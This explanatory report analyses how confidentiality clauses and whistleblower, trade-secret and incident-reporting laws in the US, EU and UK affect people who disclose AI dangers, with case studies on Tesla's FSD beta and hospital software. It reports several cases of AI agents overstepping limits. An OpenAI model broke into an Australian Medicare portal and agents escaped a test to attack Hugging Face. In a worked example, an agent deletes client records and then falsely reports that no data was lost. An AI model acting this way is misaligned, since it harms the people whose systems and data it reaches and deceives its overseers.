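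The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people who report lawbreaking immunity from trade secret claims (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). An individual may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

Customers and testers can use this immunity, because it does not depend on employment. It covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention breach of contract, so a developer could still argue that the disclosure broke a confidentiality clause. A court might reject that argument as contrary to public policy, but the statute does not settle the question. The person must also suspect a violation of law, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any law. European officials are not on the list of recipients,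 so an engineer in San Francisco who reports to them cannot count on the immunity.

Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy that explains it, in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. If an employer omits this notice and later sues the worker, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the act. The duty does not extend to customer contracts, so customers who hold the same secret have to find out about the immunity themselves.

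Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, covers more kinds of wrongdoing and more recipients. Courts must dismiss a trade-secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. They must also dismiss a claim over a disclosure made in exercising freedom of expression, including freedom of the media. The article does not require anyone to approach an authority first. A customer who gave a journalist proof that a developer had concealed a dangerous fault could therefore rely on Article 5.

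The wording of this defence varies between member states. Under Germany's act, the test is whether the disclosure was suited to protecting the public interest, which may be easier to prove than a person's motive. In every member state, though, Article 5 blocks only the remedies that the directive provides. If a contract sets a fixed penalty for disclosure, national contract law decides whether the developer can collect it. A consumer may be able to avoid the penalty by arguing that it is an unfair term, since EU law does not hold consumers to unfair standard terms. Business customers have to rely on national law for any similar defence.

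The directive is less helpful to people who probe a system. Testing a product is a lawful way to learn a trade secret under the directive, but its preamble lets contracts forbid reverse engineering unless another law prevents such a ban.

### Workers who report a danger

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer, including employment contracts and exit agreements, that would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The rest of the agreement stays in force, so an engineer who is allowed to report a dangerous model must still keep its architecture secret unless the report requires revealing it.

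A disclosure can qualify even if nobody has broken the law, if the worker reasonably believes that the information tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The other conditions depend on the recipient, and are easiest to meet when the worker tells the employer. A worker who goes to a regulator must choose one that is on an official list and whose remit covers the problem, and must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true. A worker who goes to a newspaper faces harder tests. She must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. She must usually also have raised the matter before, or have good reason to fear reprisals or the destruction of evidence. Some of these conditions are relaxed if the danger is exceptionally serious. Section 43J does not protect customers,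 because they are not workers.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people. It protects workers, the self-employed, shareholders, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers, if they learned of a breach through their work. The breach can be in another organisation they deal with at work, so an employee of a business customer may report the AI developer that supplies her firm. The directive does not protect a person who chats with the same model at home, because that person has no work-related connection to the developer.

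Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied this directive to infringements of the act. The directive already covered several fields in which AI can do harm, including product safety, consumer protection and personal data. A report must concern an actual or likely breach of one of these laws, but the person reporting needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. A worker who thinks a model is dangerous but lawful has no clear protection unless national law goes further.

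Someone who meets the directive's conditions does not violate any restriction on disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An employer cannot make her waive this right by contract. The directive also lists early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as a possible form of retaliation, and it protects the firm a whistleblower works for. In the EU, a developer that cuts off a business customer because one of the customer's employees reported the developer may therefore be breaking the law.

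California's SB 53, an AI-specific law in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures. The term covers only a small group of staff, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, customers and, for example, a salesperson who overhears that a safeguard has failed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought.

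Even a covered employee is protected only when she reports certain subjects to certain recipients. She may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. She may also report any violation of SB 53 itself, however small. The protected recipients are the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not the Office of Emergency Services, whose portal collects incident reports from the public. Other Californian employees are covered by the state's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to any government agency. Neither law protects a report about a danger that breaks no law and does not result from a catastrophic risk.

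No federal law yet specifically protects AI workers who report wrongdoing. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that whether existing laws protect private-sector workers depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of legal violations. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

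The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap for staff. It would protect reports of legal violations and of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and her co-authors, who support the bill, say that federal employees have worked under this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation claims into private arbitration.

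The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues instead describe contractor protection as an improvement in a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under either account, an outside evaluator working as a contractor would probably benefit, but a customer would not.

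In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also weaken state protections. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of the most powerful models, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The replaced provisions might include the whistleblower part of SB 53. By 1 December, however, Trahan was working on a version that would override only less stringent state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

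### Why publication and customers get less protection

Almost all these laws make it easier to tell an authority than to tell the public. An official can check an allegation privately before it damages anyone's reputation or reveals a trade secret to competitors, so a mistaken report does little harm. For the same reason, the American immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to disclosures made in confidence or filed under seal.

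The preference for authorities has drawbacks. An authority may lack the power or expertise to act, and other customers do not learn of the danger in the meantime. To address this, the Whistleblower Directive allows a person who has reported to an authority to go public if it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to think that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. American law has no general equivalent for AI.

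Customers get less protection than staff because most whistleblower laws grew out of employment law. These laws typically remedy dismissal with reinstatement and back pay, which are of no use to a customer. Legislators could also assume that customers were free to complain, because buyers of ordinary goods rarely promise to keep quiet about them. Google's preview terms and the confidential channels between developers and business customers do not fit that assumption.

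Customers can also suffer retaliation that these laws were not written to prevent. Even if a court strikes down a clause, the developer may still be able to close the customer's account. The Consumer Review Fairness Act voids penalties for reviews, but it does not require a company to keep serving its critics. The SEC's rule avoids part of the problem because it protects communication with the agency rather than a job. It forbids "any action" that impedes a report, which could include a threat to close an account.

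### The clerk under US and EU law

The clerk at the insurance broker wants to tell a regulator, an incident database and a journalist that an AI agent deleted client records and then displayed a message that no data was lost. In the US, the Consumer Review Fairness Act does not help her, because the broker is a company and she is not a party to the preview terms. But since she never signed the contract, the developer normally cannot sue her for breaking it. It would have to claim against the broker or accuse her of disclosing a trade secret, and a screenshot of a false message is unlikely to be one.

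She could write to the FTC or her state's attorney general. If the developer advertised the agent as safe for client records, she might reasonably suspect deceptive advertising, which is illegal, so the trade-secret immunity could apply. It would cover any trade secret in the developer's confidential reply about other testers who had lost records. But the developer might still sue the broker for breach of contract over the disclosure of that reply, and the immunity does not protect her job.

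State whistleblower laws may not protect the clerk's report either. New York's law protects an employee who reports her own employer's practices, so the clerk would have to argue that the broker's use of a faulty agent was such a practice. SB 53 does not apply, because she does not work for a frontier developer and the loss of 11 records is far from a catastrophe. If she goes to the database or the journalist, none of the American laws discussed here overrides the clauses, so she would need the broker's consent and contract terms that allow disclosure.

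EU law gives her a safer route to a regulator. The agent destroyed personal data, and the Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of data protection law. If she has reasonable grounds to suspect that the broker or the developer failed to secure the clients' data, she may report this to the national data protection authority. The AI Act is a less obvious basis for a report, because merging client records is probably not a use it classes as high-risk, and the false message breaches no clear duty in it.

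She could include the log, the screenshots and the developer's confidential reply, as long as she reasonably believes each is necessary to reveal the breach. Neither the preview terms nor her employment contract could then make her liable. The broker may not punish her for the report, and if the developer cancelled the broker's account in response, that could also count as retaliation.

She would usually have to give the authority its three months before going to the journalist or the database, because eleven lost policies are unlikely to count as an imminent danger to the public. If she went public sooner, Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive might defeat a trade-secret claim, but it would not stop the broker from disciplining her. Whenever she publishes, she should remove the clients' names, because none of these laws gives her a general right to expose their records.

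### Protection by signatory and recipient

In the table, "protected" means one of the laws above overrides the clause if the person meets that law's conditions. "Unprotected" means none of those laws overrides the clause, although the contract itself may allow the disclosure. The table leaves out reports to the developer, which these clauses rarely forbid.

| Signatory | Report to an authority | Report to a database, journalist or open forum |
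|---|---|---|
| Consumer, US | Protected for a review of a paid product; unclear for confidential details | Protected for a review of a paid product; unprotected for confidential details |
| Consumer, EU | Unclear | Unclear |
| Business customer's employee, US | Protected for securities violations; otherwise unclear | Unprotected |
| Business customer's employee, EU | Protected for suspected breaches of the EU laws covered | Protected if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent; otherwise unclear |
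| Preview tester, US | Protected for securities violations; otherwise unclear | Unclear for an individual on standard terms; unprotected for a company's tester |
| Preview tester, EU | Protected for suspected breaches if she tests as part of her work; otherwise unclear | For testing at work, same as for a business customer's employee; otherwise unclear |
| Outside evaluator, US | Protected for securities violations; otherwise unclear | Unprotected |
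| Outside evaluator, EU | Protected for suspected breaches of the EU laws covered | Same as for a business customer's employee |
| Developer's employee, US | Protected for securities violations and, in many states, other suspected lawbreaking; unclear for lawful dangers | Mostly unprotected |
| Developer's employee, EU | Protected for suspected breaches of the EU laws covered | Same as for a business customer's employee |
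| Developer's employee, UK | Protected for suspected lawbreaking or danger to health or safety, if the regulator's remit covers it | Protected only under the stricter conditions for going public |

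## Incident-reporting duties and the people they leave out

Confidentiality clauses usually don't prevent disclosures that the law requires. But in California, New York and the EU, the duty to report AI incidents falls mainly on developers and covers only serious harm. Most customers and testers have no such duty, so if they report voluntarily, they cannot use the exception for disclosures "required by law" in OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms.

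### Who must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Another firm, ZwillGen, writes that all frontier developers must report incidents, and the statute's wording supports this reading.

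The duty covers "critical safety incidents". *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists three kinds. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to harm such as death or injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is again more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The statute adds a fourth kind, the only one that can count before anyone has suffered harm. In this kind, a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

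New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that aligned some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* says the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If so, a developer can postpone its deadline by investigating slowly.

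The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Serious injury to a single patient is therefore enough, and a recruitment tool that illegally rejected disabled applicants could qualify without physically injuring anyone.

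Article 73 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that put them on the market, to report these incidents. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 73 itself was not postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system were, so the duty probably binds nobody before those dates. Makers of medical devices will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because they already report injuries under a separate law.

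Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The article sets no fixed deadline for reporting incidents, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets several.

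| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 55, in force | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
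| AI Act, Article 73, probably from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority (product regulator) of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

According to the statute's text on CounselStack, a Californian report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The EU lets a provider file an incomplete report and finish it later. Under Article 73, the provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

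### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model could not find the answer, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it ran commands on the server without a password. It also read internal files and wrote new ones, according to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

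Most of the dates come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. It was still 18 June in California, which is probably why some accounts give the earlier date. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review that followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

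The agency's staff first saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took another 14 to announce it.

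OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary committee the same reason on 6 October. He added that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. None of these accounts cites a confidentiality clause as a reason.

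OpenAI had some reason to want more facts, because its first notice was wrong or incomplete on an important point. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of the model accessing credentials, meaning passwords or keys, but later that month it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. But four weeks of checking had not prevented the mistake, and during those weeks Services Australia did not know that its server had a security flaw. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned to report sooner, "even with partial information". KBC reports that OpenAI has since told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

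The proposal for secrecy in the tabled documents came from the Australian side, more than a week after OpenAI's email. On 18 September a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was going to publish the breach. Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer at Services Australia, replied by text message that he would "seek agreement" that OpenAI would publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The message does not show that an agreement was signed. A short silence can be reasonable while an agency checks its logs, but a victim of an AI incident may also want to keep the incident quiet.

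Probably none of the laws in the table obliged OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California had already taken the view that the far larger Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. The EU's duties also fit the case poorly, since the model was unreleased, the server was in Australia and the breach caused none of the serious harms the AI Act lists.

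If SB 53 had applied, its 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Even then, the report would have gone to an office in California, and SB 53 does not list foreign governments or the organisation whose server a model has entered among those the office may share it with. OpenAI could therefore have met every deadline without Services Australia learning of the incident.

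### Incidents below the threshold

The public depends on developers to volunteer information about incidents like this one. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It had also begun to set its own deadlines for disclosure. An email among the tabled documents cites news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12.

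A company that sets its own reporting deadlines can also change them, and outsiders cannot tell what it has left out of its reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these figures, and they do not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of dozens of incidents. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and that every major laboratory faces the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI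 over Hugging Face hack*.

The suit relies on the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed. That wording would have fit the Hugging Face attack better, though a developer could still have argued that looking at health statistics did not increase the risk of critical harm.

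A high threshold has a practical justification, since a state office that received a report of every misstep could miss the serious ones. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. But the threshold in SB 53 is so high that the office may learn about dangerous behaviour only after a disaster. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

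OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Medicare breach closely fits that description. However, in the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for monitoring, and a developer could monitor thoroughly without telling anyone what it found. The Australian government is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome such a rule.

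### How a duty changes what a contract allows

A developer with a duty to report is in the simplest position. Suppose an OpenAI frontier model causes a fatal accident at a customer's factory, and the evidence includes the customer's confidential records. OpenAI's contract requires it to keep those records confidential, but an exception for legally required disclosure lets it send California what SB 53 requires, after reasonable efforts to notify the customer. The exception covers only what the law requires. A short statement of what happened does not require the factory's full production logs, so OpenAI would need the customer's consent or an order from an authority to send them.

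If the model only wipes the factory's order book, SB 53 does not apply. OpenAI may still describe its model's behaviour to anyone, but it generally needs the customer's permission to share the customer's records.

SB 53 does not require a business that deploys someone else's model to report incidents, however serious. If a factory reported a death involving such a model to the state's AI portal, the report would be voluntary, though workplace safety law would separately require the factory to report the death to a different agency. The factory could describe what its staff saw, but it could not attach a confidential email in which the developer admitted that the same fault had appeared at other plants.

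Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. An employer whose recruitment tool had illegally rejected disabled applicants would then have a legal duty to report, and the exception would cover its report. The exception is less certain to cover the vendor's confidential email about other employers, because the duty concerns "that incident". The employer could tell the authority that it held further correspondence and wait for a formal demand, which would make disclosure compulsory, but revealing that the correspondence existed might itself be a breach.

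An older law can also turn a voluntary report into a required one. The AI Act probably does not require the insurance broker to report that its AI agent deleted client records. But under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the accidental loss of personal data is a breach. If the broker is in the EU, it must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Losing the insurance records of eleven clients could easily put their rights at risk. The broker would then have to report the deletion, and the authority could learn of it without the clerk having to become a whistleblower.

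None of these laws requires ordinary users to report incidents, so the exception for legally required disclosures does not help them. This matters most to people who test a Google preview and are barred from disclosing its output.

### Routes for people with no duty

SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's. A member of the public must also explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident and say whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model, which hardly anyone outside the company could know. An Australian official who had noticed strange commands in the portal's logs in June would not have known that a model sent them, let alone an unreleased one.

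SB 53 does not void contracts that would stop a member of the public from using the portal. But the form requires only a short, plain statement, so a Google preview tester could describe a dangerous answer in her own words, which is less risky than attaching the transcript.

New York's office will have two channels for reporting critical safety incidents, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The final act leaves out the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes, so people who use these channels will have to rely on other laws for protection.

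In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they have no contract with the developer and have not been harmed. They must have grounds to think that someone has infringed the act, so evidence that an AI system is dangerous may not be enough. A user can already complain about a company that hides the fact that its chatbot is a machine, because the act forbids that in most circumstances. A patient with evidence that a hospital's triage system makes bad decisions has fewer grounds for complaint until the high-risk rules apply.

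The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a complainant can go to court if the data protection authority fails to respond. Article 85 also does not release anyone from a contract, so a complainant bound by a confidentiality clause may still need the protection of the Whistleblower Directive.

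Under Article 89 of the AI Act, companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems may also complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. They must give reasons and describe the facts, and might need the provider's confidential technical documents to do that well. Because the complaint is voluntary, the "required by law" exception would not cover disclosing those documents.

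### What the authorities publish

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and publishes only an anonymised annual summary. When state officials share a report, they must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity. Large developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The exemption covers these summaries too, though they could be the most useful documents for anyone worried about unreleased models.

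New York's office will issue annual public reports, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, as Davis Polk explains, so what developers must file may change if the federal government adopts its own rules.

The AI Act does not require anyone to publish individual incident reports. National authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents immediately, but Article 78 requires both the authorities and the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. That article makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. A citizen can request documents from the Commission under EU transparency law, but the Commission may withhold them to protect a company's commercial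 interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

Keeping these reports secret may make developers franker, because competitors and opponents in court cannot obtain them. But the rules restrict only what the authorities release, so a customer who has filed a report in California can still publish the same account if her contract allows it, and a developer can publish its own.

Although Australia had no special rules on AI incident reports, it has released more about the Medicare breach than California's annual summary is likely to reveal about any single event. The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November 2026 after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They include OpenAI's first email, the agency's internal rating of the breach as "low" impact and McDonald's message about keeping it out of the public domain.

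## Users under gag clauses in cars, hospitals and video generation

Drivers, hospital staff and artists have all used software under terms that limited what they could tell others about it. Tesla dropped its confidentiality agreement with the first testers of its Full Self-Driving software two weeks after the press revealed the terms in 2021. Congress banned most such restrictions in contracts for hospital record systems. The restrictions on artists testing OpenAI's video generator Sora became public in 2024, when some of them let anyone online use the tool.

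### Tesla's hand-picked drivers

Tesla released a beta (test) version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2020. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It steers through city streets and responds to traffic signals, but the driver must stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel. Only about 2,000 customers had the beta at first, according to Claims Journal, and Tesla charged as much as $10,000 for the software.

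Tesla chose these customers itself. *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics*, the Vice article that revealed their non-disclosure agreement, describes them as investors, fan club presidents and other declared enthusiasts. All of them had signed the agreement, and Vice's reporters confirmed its wording with several testers. Tesla forbade the testers to speak to journalists or take journalists on test rides. It let them post on social media but asked them to do so "responsibly and selectively" and to consider sharing fewer videos. It also reminded them that many people wanted the company to fail.

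Accounts of the agreement differ. Not a Tesla App, a website for owners, describes a complete ban on posting images or videos and on discussing the beta. Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla shouldn't have an NDA for its Full Self-Driving* (2021) is closer to Vice's account, in which Tesla did not ban unflattering videos outright but encouraged testers to censor themselves. Vice's version is more credible because its reporters checked the wording with people who had signed the agreement.

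Tesla published no data on how the beta performed, so the videos were the best public evidence of whether the software was safe. The pedestrians and cyclists around the cars had never agreed to take part in a test. Other companies testing software on public roads, such as Waymo and Cruise, mostly used paid, trained drivers.

The agreement came to light after a quarrel over one of these videos. On 14 September 2021 Galileo Russell, a tester with a YouTube channel, posted a video of his car driving under the Seattle monorail. The car swerved right across a crosswalk, towards several pedestrians, and he had to brake and take the wheel. Taylor Ogan, who owns a hedge fund, shared the clip on Twitter, where it spread widely. Russell told Ogan to delete it and threatened to contact his employer. Russell then took down his video, telling viewers that Tesla did not want testers to share every clip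 and that he would be more selective in future.

Many other testers ignored Tesla's advice about videos. Kim Paquette, a tester in Rhode Island, posted an 18-minute drive in which she had to intervene several times a minute, and wrote that the new version was failing at tasks the old one could do. Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* (2021) reported that such footage was easy to find and that Tesla had not had it removed from YouTube. WhichCar reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, admitted that many testers were ignoring the agreement.

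Testers were much more careful with journalists. Vice approached eight of them. Four did not reply, three declined to speak on the record, and one spoke anonymously, on condition that the reporter not ask specifically what the software could do. Most of those who declined feared losing access to the beta rather than being sued, and two said they mainly wanted to avoid making Tesla look bad. Journalists could therefore see failures on YouTube but could not easily ask drivers how often they happened.

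There was a case for some secrecy. Teslarati (2021) argued that the agreement made sense because testers used a version of Tesla's proprietary software that consumers would probably never receive. It added that the first testers had recorded no accidents in nearly 12 months, though this record would be more convincing if they had been free to discuss it with reporters. The tester who spoke to Vice complained that people see one very bad clip and never look at the software again, although it improves within months.

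Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people work with automated machines, told Vice that a car may handle the monorail today and fail there tomorrow, because the software does not learn about the world the way a human driver does. If he is right, a clip of one successful drive proves little, and viewers also need to see the tester's failures, which selective posting removes.

Tesla soon dropped the agreement. When asked about it at a conference in late September, Musk said he did not know why Tesla required it and that the company probably didn't need it. Tesla began releasing version 10.2 of the beta without it around 11 October. Musk seemed to confirm the change on Twitter, joking that the agreement would be "available in perforated rolls". The timing may also be partly because Tesla was about to give the beta to many more drivers. It would choose them by safety score rather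 than enthusiasm, and they might have been less willing to keep quiet.

### The regulator's letter and Tesla's missing answer

On 12 October the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA 2021), wrote to Tesla about the agreement. Its chief counsel, Ann Carlson, explained that the agency relies on consumers' reports to find defects, and called any agreement that might "prevent or dissuade" testers from sending them "unacceptable". Tesla had already dropped the agreement, so the letter did not prompt that decision unless the company knew it was coming.

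Carlson also objected to limits on what testers could say in public, because these too made it harder for NHTSA to obtain safety information. Most laws distinguish sharply between reporting to an authority and going public. Her objection is a reason to doubt that distinction, since a regulator may learn of a defect from a public video that nobody sent to the agency.

With the letter, NHTSA sent a special order that required Tesla to answer four requests under oath by 1 November. It asked for copies of the customer and employee agreements and an explanation of how each group accepted them. It also asked whether Tesla made ordinary owners accept terms that discouraged them from discussing Autopilot, its more widely available driver-assistance system. NHTSA defined a non-disclosure agreement as one that limits or discourages discussion "in any way", so Tesla could not avoid the questions by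 arguing that it had only given advice. Late or incomplete answers could cost Tesla $22,992 a day, up to about $115 million.

The agreements were called "unacceptable", but Carlson cited no law that forbids them and relied instead on NHTSA's power to demand safety information. The Consumer Review Fairness Act might have voided some of Tesla's terms, since the testers were individuals and many had presumably paid for the software, but NHTSA does not enforce that act.

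Neither Tesla's answer to the order nor any finding by NHTSA about the agreements appears to be public. News reports from late October 2021 describe Tesla's reply to a different request, the questions about Autopilot that NHTSA sent on 31 August after a series of crashes into police cars and fire engines. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla sent a partial response and asked NHTSA to keep all of it confidential. Mihalascu (2021), in *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential*, notes that Tesla still had until 1 November to answer the more recent requests.

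Tesla may also have requested confidentiality for its answer about the agreements, in which case the public would see almost nothing of it. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021), a memo from the same investigation, explains that no public version of a response is available because the confidentiality request covers all of it.

NHTSA later upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of Teslas from model years 2014 to 2021. NHTSA (2024) lists another special order to Tesla, from July 2023, among the documents for this analysis. The order is apparently about the driver monitoring system.

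The agency depended on what drivers told it. In January 2022 it emailed Tesla to ask for the beta on a Tesla it owned, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces*. It had already tried to get access by earning a good safety score, as ordinary owners did, but had failed. Musk agreed only after the email surfaced on social media.

### Gag clauses in hospital software

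An electronic health record is the software in which a hospital or doctor's practice keeps patients' notes, prescriptions and test results. In 2024, 99% of US hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to survey data in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Many use the same products, so a nurse who notices that a screen shows a dose in the wrong unit has information that could protect patients in other hospitals.

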